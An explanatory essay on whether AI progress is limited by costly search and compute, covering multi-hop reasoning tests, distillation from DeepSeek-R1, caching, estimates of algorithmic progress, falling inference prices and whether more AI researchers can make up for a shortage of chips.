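A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, so amortisation should fail when an answer depends on a long chain of steps. Ruoss and colleagues saw signs of this in small chess networks that had the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Networks with two or four layers solved about 40% to 55% of the puzzles, while those with eight or more solved about 80%. AlphaGo Zero also had trouble with ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board through a series of forced moves. It mastered them only late in its training, though human beginners learn them early.

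Researchers test language models for the same limit with questions that chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Each link is called a hop. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had to answer without written reasoning. It correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions, 34% of three-hop questions and almost no four-hop questions. If each hop had the same independent chance of failing, 60% on two hops would imply about 46% on three and 36% on four. Accuracy fell faster than that, as we would expect if the network ran out of sequential steps, although the longer questions may also have used more obscure facts.

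For those scores, the tester added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which let the model do more computation before answering. Without the numbers, it answered 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop questions correctly.

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage chains of four or five hops, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One group of questions starts with a city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Subramani identified the city in increasingly roundabout ways and asked each version 20 to 50 times.

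| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but calling the Danube the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but calling Ulm the birthplace of Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |

(In the second description, which is Subramani's own, only one capital counts as the right answer.) Subramani thinks that someone who knew all the facts could answer any of these in under two minutes. Astra's horizon of perhaps half an hour is therefore an average over many kinds of question, and Astra can still fail at much shorter tasks if they need enough steps in sequence. Both models also scored zero on a short coded message.

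Novel problems should be difficult for a different reason. The training examples may contain nothing similar enough to generalise from. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes teaching invented facts to models, including GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts without written reasoning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, so they had learned the invented facts well enough to use them. This failure matters because newly discovered facts are what researchers most need to combine, though these are old models and the latest ones may not fail in the same way.

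Under the break-even rule, training a network to solve a rare type of problem can cost more than it saves. If the network needs 1,000 solved examples, and each takes a $100 search, training saves money only if that type of problem comes up more than about 1,010 times afterward. Gershman and Goodman similarly expect an efficient mind to store the answers it needs often and work out the rest as needed.

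Many research questions need answering only once, so training a network to learn the answers in advance would save no work overall. A network could still learn which experiments are worth trying, as AlphaZero learned which moves were worth examining. That judgement applies to many questions and shortens each search, but someone still has to run the experiments.

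## Can others copy the result and skip the search?

Once one developer has run the experiments, others may be able to use the results without repeating the work. The most direct way is distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher model.

### Learning from worked solutions

A reasoning trace is the chain of thought that a model writes on the way to an answer, together with the answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used traces from its reasoning model to train six smaller ones:

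1. The teacher attempted each problem several times and wrote out its reasoning.
2. DeepSeek kept the correct answers and threw away the rest, along with traces that were hard to read. This left about 600,000 examples.
3. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions. The average example was about 5,400 tokens long.
4. Each student went through the examples two or three times, learning to predict the next token, as in pre-training.

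The students did no trial and error of their own, which saved a lot of computation. In DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, a model writes 16 answers to each question, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If all 16 get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in about 85% of groups. With a trace, it gets a complete solution straight away and can learn from every token.

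DeepSeek reports that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, took 101,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one chip), and making the examples for the students took 5,000. It doesn't report how long the students took to train. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, a student with 32 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1,000 to 2,000 GPU hours if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. Making the examples and training one student therefore took roughly a fifteenth of the chip time that the reinforcement learning did. Each further student of that size could reuse the examples, so adding one would take only about 1% to 2% of the reinforcement learning time.

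### The same model trained both ways

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could have found the reasoning itself. It trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 512 attempts per step, and another copy on the 800,000 examples.

| Benchmark | Own reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
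| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled copy beat its twin on every benchmark with far less training than the twin's five million attempts. On AIME, it closed most of the gap to its teacher, R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

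*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from results like these that small models can carry out good reasoning strategies but can't discover them. DeepSeek's early experiments fit this explanation. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their answers got longer and more repetitive but no more accurate on AIME.

But small models can discover some things without copying a reasoning model. DeepSeek later applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning models and so can't have learned from their traces. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. A distilled model of the same size scored 55.5%, although it started from a newer base.

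*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) compares the range of problems that models can solve at least once in many attempts. In its tests, reinforcement learning made a model more reliable but didn't let it solve problems outside the original model's range. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 went beyond that range because it had learned new ways of reasoning from R1. These were small models from early 2025, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning has the same limit in today's largest models.

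Distillation still requires somebody to train the teacher model. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek conclude that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. They also tried to improve their model by training it to imitate its own searches, as AlphaGo Zero did, but found that text has far too many possible continuations and that they couldn't train a model to judge unfinished reasoning reliably.

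### How good can the copy get?

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how a student's quality depends on its teacher, its own size and the amount of data. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. In their version of distillation, the student sees the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, not just the token that actually came next. They measured quality by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In simplified form, their formula is

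L_student = L_teacher + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. A larger student trained on more data gets closer to its teacher. The teacher's size and training affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it rises as the teacher improves relative to what the student could have learned alone. Beyond some point, g rises so fast that a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. The best teacher for a small student may therefore be a mediocre model, and a developer can't shrink the best model to any size without losing ability.

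Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation saves computation only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer that has no teacher and wants only one small model is better off training it directly. Even when a teacher already exists, ordinary training matches distillation once the student has enough data and compute.

That last finding may not apply to reasoning. The experiments covered pre-training, where the text contains the right answer to every prediction, so a student can always learn without a teacher. No such text exists for a new way of reasoning until some model or person has written it. In DeepSeek's comparison, a student trained without a teacher still trailed a distilled copy of the same model after five million attempts, though it might have caught up in a much longer run.

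### Do students fail on unfamiliar problems?

A student might learn to produce the kind of reasoning that works on popular benchmarks without gaining the teacher's broader ability. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on MATH-500 by 83.9% to 74.6%. But it scored only 33.8% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, against 49.9% for GPT-4o and 25% for random guessing. About half of its training examples were mathematics and only about 1% were science. A lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because the student also did worse than GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, although a quarter of its examples were about code. Small models also have less room for knowledge, and the 32-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

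*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that distilled models can solve some new types of problem, so some learning does carry over. Broader evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How far behind are open models?* compares them on 17 benchmarks with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The open models were about four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

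This suggests that open models lose about four months of progress on unfamiliar questions, which is a real weakness but far from a collapse. It is only indirect evidence about distillation, because many open models owe much of their ability to other methods, and a developer can do well on public benchmarks by training on similar questions or leaked ones.

### How much thinking is repeated?

The economist Tom Cunningham expects much of the cost of run-time reasoning to be temporary, because the same problems keep coming up. A company can store an answer and return it when someone asks the same question (exact caching) or a similar one (fuzzy caching). It can also send familiar problems to a cheaper model, or distil the solutions into its next model. Answers may also become public knowledge and help to solve other problems. For instance, the formula for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture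 is now public, so nobody has to search for one again.

How much this saves depends on the share of computation that goes to recurring problems. Call that share r, and let k be the cost of reusing an answer as a fraction of the cost of finding it. Reuse then cuts the total by a factor of

1 / (1 − r + rk)

If reusing a result takes no computation and half of the computation goes to recurring problems, reuse cuts the total by half. A tenfold reduction requires that share to be at least 90%, and a hundredfold reduction requires at least 99%. If reuse takes 1% as much computation as a fresh search, a 99% share reduces the total only about 50-fold.

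The savings from caching depend on how much computation the repeated questions require, not on how many questions repeat. Suppose a company answers 90 easy questions at one cent each and ten hard ones at $10 each. If all the easy questions recur and none of the hard ones do, caching covers 90% of the questions but saves less than 1% of the money.

Fuzzy caching also makes mistakes. *TweakLLM* (2025) describes an earlier system that reportedly found a stored answer for up to 68.8% of questions, with up to 97% of those matches correct. At that rate, caching could cut the cost by a factor of about three at most, if all the questions cost the same. But *TweakLLM* criticises the earlier researchers' tests and points out that matching software can confuse questions with similar words but opposite meanings. A stricter matching rule avoids more of these errors but finds fewer stored answers. The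 test questions also came from a specially assembled dataset, so the figure is weak evidence about hard research.

Reuse gives takeoff a large but limited boost. If 90% of the computation in AI research went to recurring work, eliminating that work would let the same chips do ten times as much research. After that, nearly all the computation would go to new problems, and the speed of progress would depend on how much search they need, because each discovery would still have to be found before it could be reused.

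Results also have to spread before others can reuse them. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) distinguishes models that mainly share existing knowledge from newer models that create new knowledge because developers train them against the real world instead of human judgement. A company naturally sells existing knowledge to as many people as possible, but new knowledge may be worth more if fewer people have it. If developers sell new knowledge exclusively, rivals may have to pay to repeat the search.

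### How far behind are the followers?

The lag between open and closed models roughly shows how quickly others can match a result. Researchers usually measure it as the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, and finds that the lag peaked at almost ten months around December 2024. By mid-2026 it had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months, and the best open model, GLM-5.2, had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

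Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier on its own index by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. The gap is wider in hacking, where AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Followers also match earlier frontier models with smaller ones. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most a year behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

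These lags are much shorter than we would expect if every developer had to repeat the whole search at its original cost. But distillation is not the only reason. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, used about a tenth as much computation as the next best open model, Meta's Llama 3, largely because of improvements in its design. R1-Zero then learned to reason by reinforcement learning, not by copying a teacher model's reasoning traces. Followers also read published research, hire experienced staff and know from the leaders' success which goals are achievable.

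General improvements in training are probably too slow to explain such short lags by themselves. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to match a given model falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer that starts three months late saves only about a quarter of the computation. To catch up with much less computation, it needs better methods of its own or a shortcut such as distillation.

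Nobody outside the companies can say how much each of these contributes. Closed developers have accused some rivals of distilling their models without permission, but the public evidence doesn't show how much ability the rivals gained that way. Some copying is accidental. DeepSeek says it trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

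Followers can stay three months behind a slow leader as easily as a fast one, so a short lag doesn't mean that the leaders are advancing quickly. The newsletter Interconnects argues that open models are always catching up because closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take over more repetitive work, while closed developers may pull ahead by using reinforcement learning on feedback from their own customers. Rivals don't have access to that feedback. If leading developers also kept their best models private, followers that depend on distillation would fall further behind, while those that can do their own search would be less affected.

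## Has algorithmic progress been removing the waste?

If poor algorithms account for most of the computation AI uses, better algorithms should keep reducing the amount needed for a given result. Researchers call the factor by which a new method reduces that amount its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method takes 10^21 FLOP to train a model to a certain score and a new method takes 2 × 10^20, the gain is five. The measure counts all savings, whether or not the saved computation was used for search.

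### The estimate of 22,000

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and fitted a formula in which each passing year acts like extra parameters and extra training data. The formula implied that the computation needed for a given quality of prediction had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, that made training about 22,000 times more efficient. Growth in computation still improved the models more than better algorithms did.

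The formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this assumption can distort the result. If the companies with the best algorithms beat their rivals while using less data, data looks less useful than it is, and the formula overestimates algorithmic progress. If the companies with the best algorithms instead use the largest datasets, the formula underestimates it. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year came out as 93% in a case of the first kind and 16.5% in a case of the second.

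There is some evidence for the first kind. The exponent that describes how much extra data helps is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' formula. As a first pass, Whitfill concludes that the formula overstates the yearly growth rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Because growth compounds, this correction would reduce a total gain of 22,000 to about three (its ninth root), not to 2,400 (a ninth of it). Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and isn't sure whether the formula overstates or understates progress.

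Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*. Ho still thinks progress is fast, and guesses that the training compute needed for a given ability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This guess includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which the 2024 estimate left out. But the data are poor. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which works out to an absurd 244-million-fold improvement per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, and also got a very wide range of estimates.

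### Rebuilding the old models

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem, because the researchers decide how much computation each algorithm gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They began with ablations, undoing one improvement at a time to see how much worse the system got. Their test model was a transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and had only 3.6 million parameters.

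Most improvements were small. Rescaling the network's internal signals before each step instead of afterwards gave a gain of 1.87. A better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave 1.67, and a better way of marking word order gave 1.44. Changing how the size of the adjustments varies over training made less than a 5% difference.

The improvements also overlapped. The researchers compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the transformer would be 21.7 times more efficient, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. For four improvements made to transformers since 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the Model T because the other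 parts don't suit it, so the swap exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes. An AI that found 20 improvements of 20% each might similarly gain far less than the 38-fold that multiplication predicts.

Even with published estimates for better data and other improvements that the researchers couldn't test, the total came to less than 100. They therefore asked whether some gains grow with the amount of computation. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and measured their loss (how badly they predicted text). After subtracting 1.9, the part of the loss that they assumed no model could remove, they found

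LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093

where C is training compute in FLOP. The exponents look similar, but they imply that every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. At one level of loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. At a lower (better) level it needed 29 times as much.

The other gain that grows with scale came from the Chinchilla rule, which corrected an earlier formula that recommended models too large for their training data. The table shows Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023. They calculated each change's share from logarithms because the gains multiply.

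| Change | Gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the gain on a log scale. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, perhaps because it leaves out better data and many small improvements.

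The weakest part of this result is the extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended their curves over several orders of magnitude to reach the training runs of 2023. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the tested range. Developers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain in all of these variations, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

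### Waste that exists only at large scale

The history of transformers doesn't support the strongest version of the removable-waste view, which says that a clever enough AI could strip out the unnecessary computation and then train a far better successor on a small computer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the improvements of the whole period may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years. Transformers removed an enormous amount of waste from the largest training runs, but small runs never had most of that waste.

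Scale dependence also means that measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody improves the algorithm. Suppose a company trains a larger transformer every year without changing the design. Each year its models get more efficient relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with size. This kind of progress would stop if the company stopped adding chips.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect, using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, with nearly all of that smaller gain coming from the switch to transformers. Forethought thinks even this may understate the role of scale, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold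 gain from mixtures of experts, which are networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. Other studies found a 7- to 20-fold gain in larger training runs, and found that it grows with compute.

But small training runs have benefited from better data. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of public model designs and public text datasets, with one design and one dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, newer text gave a 12-fold gain on a set of fairly easy benchmarks, and newer designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a 1.57-fold gain per year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is again well below the product of the separate gains (about 44).

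Much of the newer text came from filtering. Developers collect an enormous number of web pages, score them and throw most of them away. This filtering is itself a search, and everybody can reuse its result. Filtering may help less at large scale, because a large model has room to learn from mediocre pages as well. The supply of text to filter is also limited.

A programmer can now train a model as good as GPT-2 for about $73. OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests a rough breakdown of this 600-fold saving:

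- 6 from cheaper hardware
- 5 from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 from running the same calculations more efficiently on the chips
- 8 from better data

If that is about right, software made a modest training run 100 times cheaper in seven years. That is a lot of waste to remove, although much of the saving came from better training text rather than better learning methods.

The same history leads Byrnes to expect a sudden takeoff. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He calls this weak evidence that researchers quickly get close to the best possible version of any given approach, and so would also quickly perfect the brain-like algorithm he expects someone to discover. His argument also depends on the new approach needing very little computation, whereas the one change of approach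 in this record, from LSTMs to transformers, brought the largest gains to those with the most chips.

### The falling price of an answer

If AI models needed less computation to run, the same chips could run more AI researchers. Companies rarely publish how much computation their models use, so economists study prices instead. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by their price, with data from April 2024 to October 2025. They kept only models that were better or cheaper than earlier ones. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. On a benchmark of real software problems, it fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but with only 13 data points, the true change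 could have been zero.

Prices can fall because of new competition, even if models use as much computation as before. To remove this effect, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can run these, so nobody can charge much more than the cost of the hardware. Prices for these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 a year on the mathematics test. Hardware costs were falling by about 30% a year, so the researchers divided these factors by 1.43. That left a factor of about three a year for better algorithms, with a plausible range of roughly 1.5 to 8.

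This is close to Ho and colleagues' rate for training, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two rates as agreeing. The agreement may be a coincidence, because so much of the training rate comes from growing scale. Byrnes thinks running costs are falling mainly because developers distill better and better large models. If so, further declines depend on somebody continuing to pay for better large models.

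The threefold rate also applies only to the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the hardware-adjusted price of a given GPQA Diamond score didn't fall. The researchers suspect that many developers were aiming for other qualities, such as speed.

Using a different method, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50. For example, matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, when a small model called Phi 4 came out. Several choices help to explain the higher figures:

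- Epoch AI tracked the price per token and left out reasoning models, which often charge less per token but write many more of them.
- It included the first years of the market, when prices may have had further to fall.
- It fitted some trends to as few as four data points, and the steepest began only after January 2024.

Epoch AI didn't separate out the effects of competition or cheaper hardware. How fast prices fell also depended on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* found that they fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

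Newer measurements suggest that prices have been falling more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts more than 21,000 list prices for each model's ability. It finds that the price per token at constant ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and didn't fall in the last six months. Zhu follows the whole market, whereas most other studies follow the cheapest model at each level of ability, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Emberson and Roodman, whose 2026 study Zhu describes, found that the cost of completing a task had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data show no clear fall in cost per task, but they cover too few of the cheapest models to contradict that result.

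*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a set of 150 questions about electronic circuits, shows how both kinds of result can be true. The cost of reaching a given overall score has fallen sharply. But on questions that models could already answer before 2026, the typical cost of a fully correct answer fell only from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents, and that saving came from cheaper models becoming able to answer correctly. On any single question, correct answers have become more expensive because models now write more.

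### Less search, or cheaper arithmetic?

Most of these savings had little to do with discarding fewer candidates. The training estimates cover pre-training, which is mostly not search. The transformer gets more out of large amounts of computation, and a mixture of experts does less arithmetic for each token.

Something similar is true of running costs. In *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divide the savings into those that reduce the number of parameters a model uses and those that make each parameter cheaper to run. One method in the second group, speculative sampling, creates search waste. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and discards the bad ones. This is still cheaper overall because the large model can check a batch of tokens faster than it can write them one by one.

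Reinforcement learning depends on pre-training for good candidates, as Beren Millidge also argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), so better guidance has probably mattered more there. Better pre-trained models removed a huge amount of search, but developers first had to spend compute on the pre-training.

Older fields give clearer evidence that algorithms can reduce search. Ho and colleagues describe a contest between old and new programs for satisfiability, an NP-complete problem in which a program looks for values that make a logical formula true. Programs from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. Twenty years of better search methods therefore helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. In reinforcement learning on video games and simulated robots, the number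 of trials needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months. The tasks in both examples have exact rules and automatic scoring, which make search methods much easier to improve.

The evidence for today's language models is mixed. GPT-5.2 needed about a ninth as many tokens as o4-mini to reach the same FrontierMath score. But McFadyen and colleagues compared generations of models task by task and found that newer models did better mainly because they could solve more tasks and solved them more reliably, not because they used fewer tokens.

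Some waste clearly remains. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a comparison of 25 models. The share of tokens beyond what the answer needed varied about ninefold among them and had little to do with model size. Developers of the wordiest models can probably save many tokens by copying the others, but nobody knows how many more the most concise models could save.

Other savings have a known limit. Byrnes points out that a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, so a company that already gets 60% of its chips' rated speed can gain at most another factor of 1.7 by keeping them busier. Developers also save memory and time by storing each of a model's parameters in fewer bits, but they can't go below one bit.

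No such limit is known for new designs, and the largest recorded gain came from a new design, the transformer, which replaced the LSTM. One such case is too little evidence to predict how soon researchers, human or AI, will find something comparable. They might also need a lot of computation to recognise it, because a design that is far better at large scale can look ordinary, or even worse than its rivals, in a small test.

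## Does AI research itself depend on costly trial and error?

To find out whether a new training method works better, a researcher usually has to train one model with it and another without it, then compare them. These runs occupy chips for hours or weeks. Suppose a project takes one week of thinking and coding and three weeks of running experiments. An AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would shorten the project only from four weeks to three. To speed it up much more, the AI would have to run fewer or smaller experiments, or get more chips.

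### Thought and experiment

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, made a wider version of this argument in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. Thinkism is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thinking alone. He imagines an AI smarter than any human appearing on 12 February 2045, and expects "not much" to happen the next day. He argues that no intelligence could work out how cells age from the existing literature, because the data needed to find the right hypothesis don't exist yet. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can help, but someone has to check a simulated cell against real cells, and greater intelligence doesn't make real cells grow faster. Kelly accepts that AI will accelerate science and denies only that discoveries would be instant.

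This argument mostly doesn't apply to mathematics, since OpenAI's model could prove 372 results without a laboratory. AI research falls between mathematics and the laboratory sciences. It needs experiments, but they run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for a cell or a collider, and better chips and software make the experiments faster. Kelly's best examples are therefore stronger evidence of how fast AI could transform medicine or physics than of how fast it could improve itself.

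Kelly also doesn't say how many experiments a discovery needs, and that number depends on who chooses them. A yes-or-no experiment with a 1% chance of success provides 0.08 bits on average, while one with even odds provides a full bit, about 12 times as much. A researcher who can recognize nearly hopeless ideas can therefore learn far more from the same chips.

### What laboratories spend on experiments

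Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion running models for customers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) calculated how much of the $5 billion went into the final training runs of released models. They did the same for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public.

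| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares limit how much perfect foresight could save. If OpenAI had known exactly which final runs to do, it could have produced the same models for about a tenth of the money, and MiniMax for a little under a quarter. The amount wasted on search is smaller than those savings, because the rest of the money also paid for useful things, such as artificial training data and basic research that may help later models. But better research could also save money by finding methods that make the final runs cheaper.

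The figures are rough. OpenAI's came from investor documents that included projections for the last months of 2024. Chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training costs are very uncertain.

A company that can copy the leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it. Spending on compute is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including compute for serving customers.

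### Can more researchers make up for a lack of chips?

Heavy spending on experiments doesn't prove that research needs them in a fixed proportion. Companies may run many experiments simply because chips are cheap compared with researchers' time. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which it is. They describe research with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

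dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of a company's algorithms, K is the compute it uses for research and L is the labour of its researchers, human or AI. The exponent φ describes whether improvements get harder to find, λ describes how much researchers get in each other's way, and θ is a constant. F combines compute and labour into a single amount of research effort:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

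The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above one, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is below one, they are complements. At zero they are strict complements, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, where ten frames and one pair make only one bicycle.

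Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the labor and compute that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes estimates of headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

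Their first version of the formula counts raw compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by using far more of it per researcher. This gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour look like good substitutes.

The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each FLOP got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The share of spending that went to wages fell, whereas it should have risen if researchers could easily replace these experiments. The estimated σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and labour look like strict complements.

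Suppose AI gives a company ten or a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips. The table shows how much total research effort would grow, assuming that compute and labour start out equally important (γ = 0.5) and ignoring λ.

| What the formula counts | σ | Ten times the researchers | A hundred times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 35 times |
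| Raw compute, with prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 2.9 times | 7.3 times |
| Experiments near the largest size | 0 | No change | No change |

The middle row comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks. In their model, a σ below one puts a ceiling on research effort however many researchers there are, which makes a software intelligence explosion unlikely. But with a σ of 0.89, the ceiling in this example is roughly 300 times the original effort, so even if compute and labour are complements, researchers may be able to achieve a lot before the ceiling matters much.

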